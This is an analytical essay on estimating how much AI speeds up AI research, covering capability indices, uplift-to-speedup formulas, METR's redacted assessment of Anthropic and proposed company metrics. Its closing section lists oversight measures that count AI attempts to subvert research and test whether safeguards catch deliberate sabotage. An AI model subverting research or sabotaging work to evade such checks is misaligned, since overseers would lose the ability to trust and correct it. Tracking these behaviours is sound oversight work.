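Like hedonic adjustment, a capability index reduces a changing product to measurable characteristics, in this case benchmark results. A hedonic regression gets its weights from the prices buyers paid, whereas Epoch AI's equation gives a benchmark more influence if it sharply separates strong models from weak ones, whether or not anyone needs what it tests. A benchmark of obscure puzzles could therefore move the index more than a benchmark of experiment design. Unlike a hedonic adjustment, the index describes quality without putting a value on it.

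A company could relate index scores to research speed by measuring how much time researchers save with models of different scores. For example, if trials with several models showed that researchers finish a fixed set of tasks 20 percent faster for every 10 points on the index, Mythos Preview's 5.8 points above the trend would make them 1.2<sup>0.58</sup>, or 1.11, times as fast as they would be with a model on the trend. If the company fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming a constant 20 percent, it would also avoid the dispute over whether the index's intervals are equal, because stretching the index would change the curve's shape but not the hours it predicts for each model.

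Model prices are easier to find than hours saved, but like the computer prices Pakes studied, they also reflect costs and competition. A curve based on hours saved would apply only to the tasks in the trials. Once researchers moved from writing code to choosing experiments, the company would have to rerun the trials, because another 10 points might save them much less time.

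## Estimates of the overall pace of AI research

The pace of AI research depends on computing power as well as on how fast researchers work, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. One way to estimate the overall pace is to start from researcher uplift and adjust it for computing power. At Anthropic, METR instead measured how fast the company's models were improving, then asked how much of the change was due to AI.

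### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

The rule that Kwa takes from Greenblatt treats progress as the product of two inputs:

pace of research = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

A 1 percent rise in labour speeds up research by about 0.55 percent, and doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace. Under this rule, with computing power unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 corresponds to the R&D speedup of 1.77 given earlier.

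The exponents are rough, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Exponent on labour | R&D speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 5.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 |

Anthropic has said that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which suggests an even lower exponent. If it meant the fourfold median from its staff poll, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.19. An uplift of 2.83 would then speed up research by a factor of only 1.22.

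All these versions assume that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. To some extent it can, since researchers with more time can plan experiments better and learn more from small ones. But if an idea needs a test that fills the company's machines for a month, faster researchers just wait. Greenblatt's rule sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 1. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

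R&D speedup = 1 ÷ (0.55/uplift + 0.45)

| Elasticity | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 10 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.55 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also distinguishes the progress that comes from better algorithms from the progress that comes from training models with more computing power. Faster researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because the other half continues at its old pace. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times and gives labour and experiments equal weight in finding better algorithms, so the uplift to labour has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

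Applying the same step to Kwa's figure lowers the result. An uplift of 2.83 would make algorithms improve 1.68 times as fast. Overall progress would then be 1.34 times as fast if algorithms account for half of it, and 1.45 times as fast if they account for two thirds.

Cotra argues that the uplift must be even higher by now, because easy discoveries run out. Suppose a company used to double its staff every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find. At twice the pace, ideas become harder to find twice as fast, so the company's labour must quadruple every year. If the company still only doubles its staff, the uplift from AI has to double every year to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that the uplift has reached about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 with the company's internal models, though staff have overestimated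 such gains before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Cotra's calculation starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

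*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their judgement covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

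If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it suggests that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide to its progress.

The index can't show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute, and a rough calculation shows why company records could settle this. Suppose Anthropic's training compute used to grow fourfold a year and accounted for half of all progress. For compute alone to double the overall pace, its contribution would have to triple, which means growth of 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64-fold, a year. METR would almost certainly have noticed growth that fast.

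The possibility that progress became easier is harder to rule out. Epoch AI notes that the move to reasoning models coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Companies that discover a productive new way to train models may improve them faster for a while, whether people or AI do the research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR's guess that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is based on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

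If the overall pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then on the simple reading used earlier, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.7. If the overall pace instead rose by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's plausible range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 or 2.1. The overall pace would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for AI's own contribution to be a doubling.

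Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. If "plausible cause" allows for some help from other factors, a total speedup of 2 is enough. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, its contribution of 1.7 is too low. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's because it averages over a period when researchers already used AI.

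### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

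Readers can therefore examine the index trend, but have to trust METR's judgement about its cause. They also have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. In an earlier post, Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to state how much it thinks AI speeds up its researchers, using a precise definition, even if the company had to withhold some of its reasons. That would reveal fewer secrets than the full report.

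### From "well short" of a doubling to about two

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the acceleration caused by AI was well short of a sustained doubling of the pace of research. It said AI was mainly speeding up engineering and had less effect on research judgement. Seven months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 2.

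Anthropic's statement covers only the effect of AI, while METR's covers the whole change in pace. An outside estimate from the same spring agrees with Anthropic's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, put the serial speedup on research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 by the time of writing. Even if all research labour had sped up by a factor of 1.6, Greenblatt's rule would give an R&D speedup of only 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

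By August, Anthropic's estimate was much higher. In its public risk report, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public wording placed Anthropic below its threshold.

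In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By METR's estimate, this had happened by the autumn.

### Whether the acceleration can continue

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating after AI had fully automated the research, even if computing power stayed fixed. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

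- more capable models supply more research labour;
- more labour adds to the total research effort, as far as computing power allows;
- more research effort produces more capable models.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability scores brought a large increase in useful labour. On the second stage, he argues that a doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power rules out strict bottlenecks. The table of elasticities shows, for example, that at an elasticity of 0.25, no amount of labour could raise the pace above 1.30.

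Even with a looser bottleneck, the pace can be close to its limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, Cotra's guess of a tenfold uplift gives a pace of 1.98, almost exactly what METR found, and doubling the uplift to 20 would raise the pace only to 2.09. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of only 3.5 would double the pace, and each further doubling of uplift would raise it by another 46 percent. METR's figure fits both cases, so a good independent measurement of uplift would be valuable. An uplift near 3.5 would suggest that computing power is not yet much of a constraint. An uplift near 10 would be more ambiguous, since Cotra arrives at that figure without assuming a strict bottleneck.

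Davidson also thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, particularly if many algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs. He counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this.

The third stage matters most to people who doubt that AI has added much labour. If progress has sped up anyway, perhaps because of reinforcement learning, each unit of research effort must be producing more improvement than before. Davidson concludes that anyone who accepts the acceleration must believe at least one stage is stronger than they previously thought. He considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

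This argument would not hold if Mythos Preview were a one-off jump, perhaps due to its size, but METR's data on training compute and on newer internal models are evidence against that. The lower estimate for all developers is harder to dismiss, because even METR gives two explanations for it.

Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but this doesn't show that the pace of improvement there has doubled. If the pace of improvement doubled only on well-specified tasks, it may have risen by much less across all the abilities that research needs.

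### Asking AI to do a whole research project

One way to check these estimates is to give AI a complete research problem instead of a single step. METR's November tests included one such problem, which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

An evaluator could also ask AI to invent a training method as good as one that people have recently found. But once that method enters the training data, later models could recall it rather than invent it, so their results would not be comparable with earlier ones. Testing with a newer method might be easier or harder, so the results would need the same kind of linking as those from a new set of time-horizon tasks.

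*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AIs' poor results on whole projects are compatible with a doubling of the pace of research at Anthropic, because AI can help people go through the cycle of idea, code, experiment and result more quickly. AI can write the code, look for bugs, notice odd data and monitor experiments. Companies can train models for these tasks by generating many examples and checking the answers, or by having the models imitate what their own researchers type. Training models to judge ideas is much harder, because evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after someone had the idea.

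Suppose a researcher spends one day thinking about the last experiment's results and choosing the next experiment, then four days writing code, fixing faults and running checks. If AI cuts the four days to one, the cycle takes two days instead of five, an uplift of 2.5. The AI could provide this uplift even if it scored zero on a test of inventing new methods.

As long as the researcher still needs a full day per cycle to choose experiments and think, the uplift can't exceed 5, even if AI does everything else instantly. Reaching Cotra's 10 would require cutting that day to half a day or less. Researchers might manage this by choosing less carefully and testing more ideas, but every extra test uses computing power. So if AI is still poor at choosing experiments, an uplift of 2.5 is much easier to explain than one of 10.

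### Measures that companies could report

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 measures for tracking automation, progress and oversight. They recommend using several together because each has weaknesses. Companies could calculate some of the measures from existing accounts, while others would need new experiments or record-keeping.

Capital share is the simplest measure. It is the percentage of AI research spending that goes to computing power, and it could rise as companies replace people with AI. It doesn't depend on any list of tasks, but it can change for reasons other than automation. For example, a company that spends $3 billion on computing power and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 75 percent. If it doubles its spending on computing power to train larger models, the share rises to 86 percent without any automation.

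Capital share could also help convert uplift to R&D speedup. Under a rule like Greenblatt's, a company that spends its money well divides it between inputs in proportion to their exponents, so a capital share of 75 percent would imply an exponent of 0.25 on the number of researchers. Speeding up researchers helps more than adding them, so 0.25 would be a lower limit on the exponent for uplift. An uplift of 2.83 would then speed up research by a factor of at least 1.3. This is only an illustration, and a real calculation would have to separate computing power for experiments from that for final training runs.

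Compute efficiency is another measure without task categories. It tracks how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines it with the growth in training compute to get "effective compute". If a later model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. This unit is more meaningful than index points, but someone still has to decide when two very different models perform equally well. In METR's pilot, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20 percent among the eight expert forecasters and 8 percent among the ten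 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

Researcher time is more sensitive to changes in the work. Chan and colleagues suggest automatic time-tracking software, which would raise privacy concerns. The records would provide the time shares a chained index needs and show how long people spend on oversight. But an hour in which someone directs five agents could count as coding, management or review, depending on the categories.

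The oversight measures include the share of AI-produced work with defects, incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research, and experiments that test whether the company's safeguards would catch deliberate sabotage. They also include AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the actions it may take without human approval. The table includes possible ways for a company to keep some of these measures comparable as tasks change.

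| Measure | What to do when the tasks change |
|---|---|
| Capital share | No re-weighting; report computing prices, pay and training separately |
| Number of researchers | No re-weighting; keep the same definition of a researcher |
| Compute efficiency | No re-weighting; raise the performance target in overlapping steps |
| Researcher time | Classify one period under both the old and new categories |
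| Staff surveys by type of task | Re-weight with old and new time shares |
| Tests of research ability | Add new tasks, and run old and new versions on the same models |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Compare rates for a fixed mix of work; also report the total |
| Attempts at subversion | Keep one definition; report both the total and the rate per agent hour |
| Sabotage caught in experiments | Update the scenarios, and test the same safeguards on both sets |

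For oversight, the number of undetected defects can matter more than a re-weighted rate. Suppose AI produces 1,000 pieces of work a month, and 5 percent have defects that reviewers miss. A year later it produces 8,000 a month, and 2 percent have defects that reviewers miss. The rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of pieces with undetected defects has risen from 50 to 160 a month.
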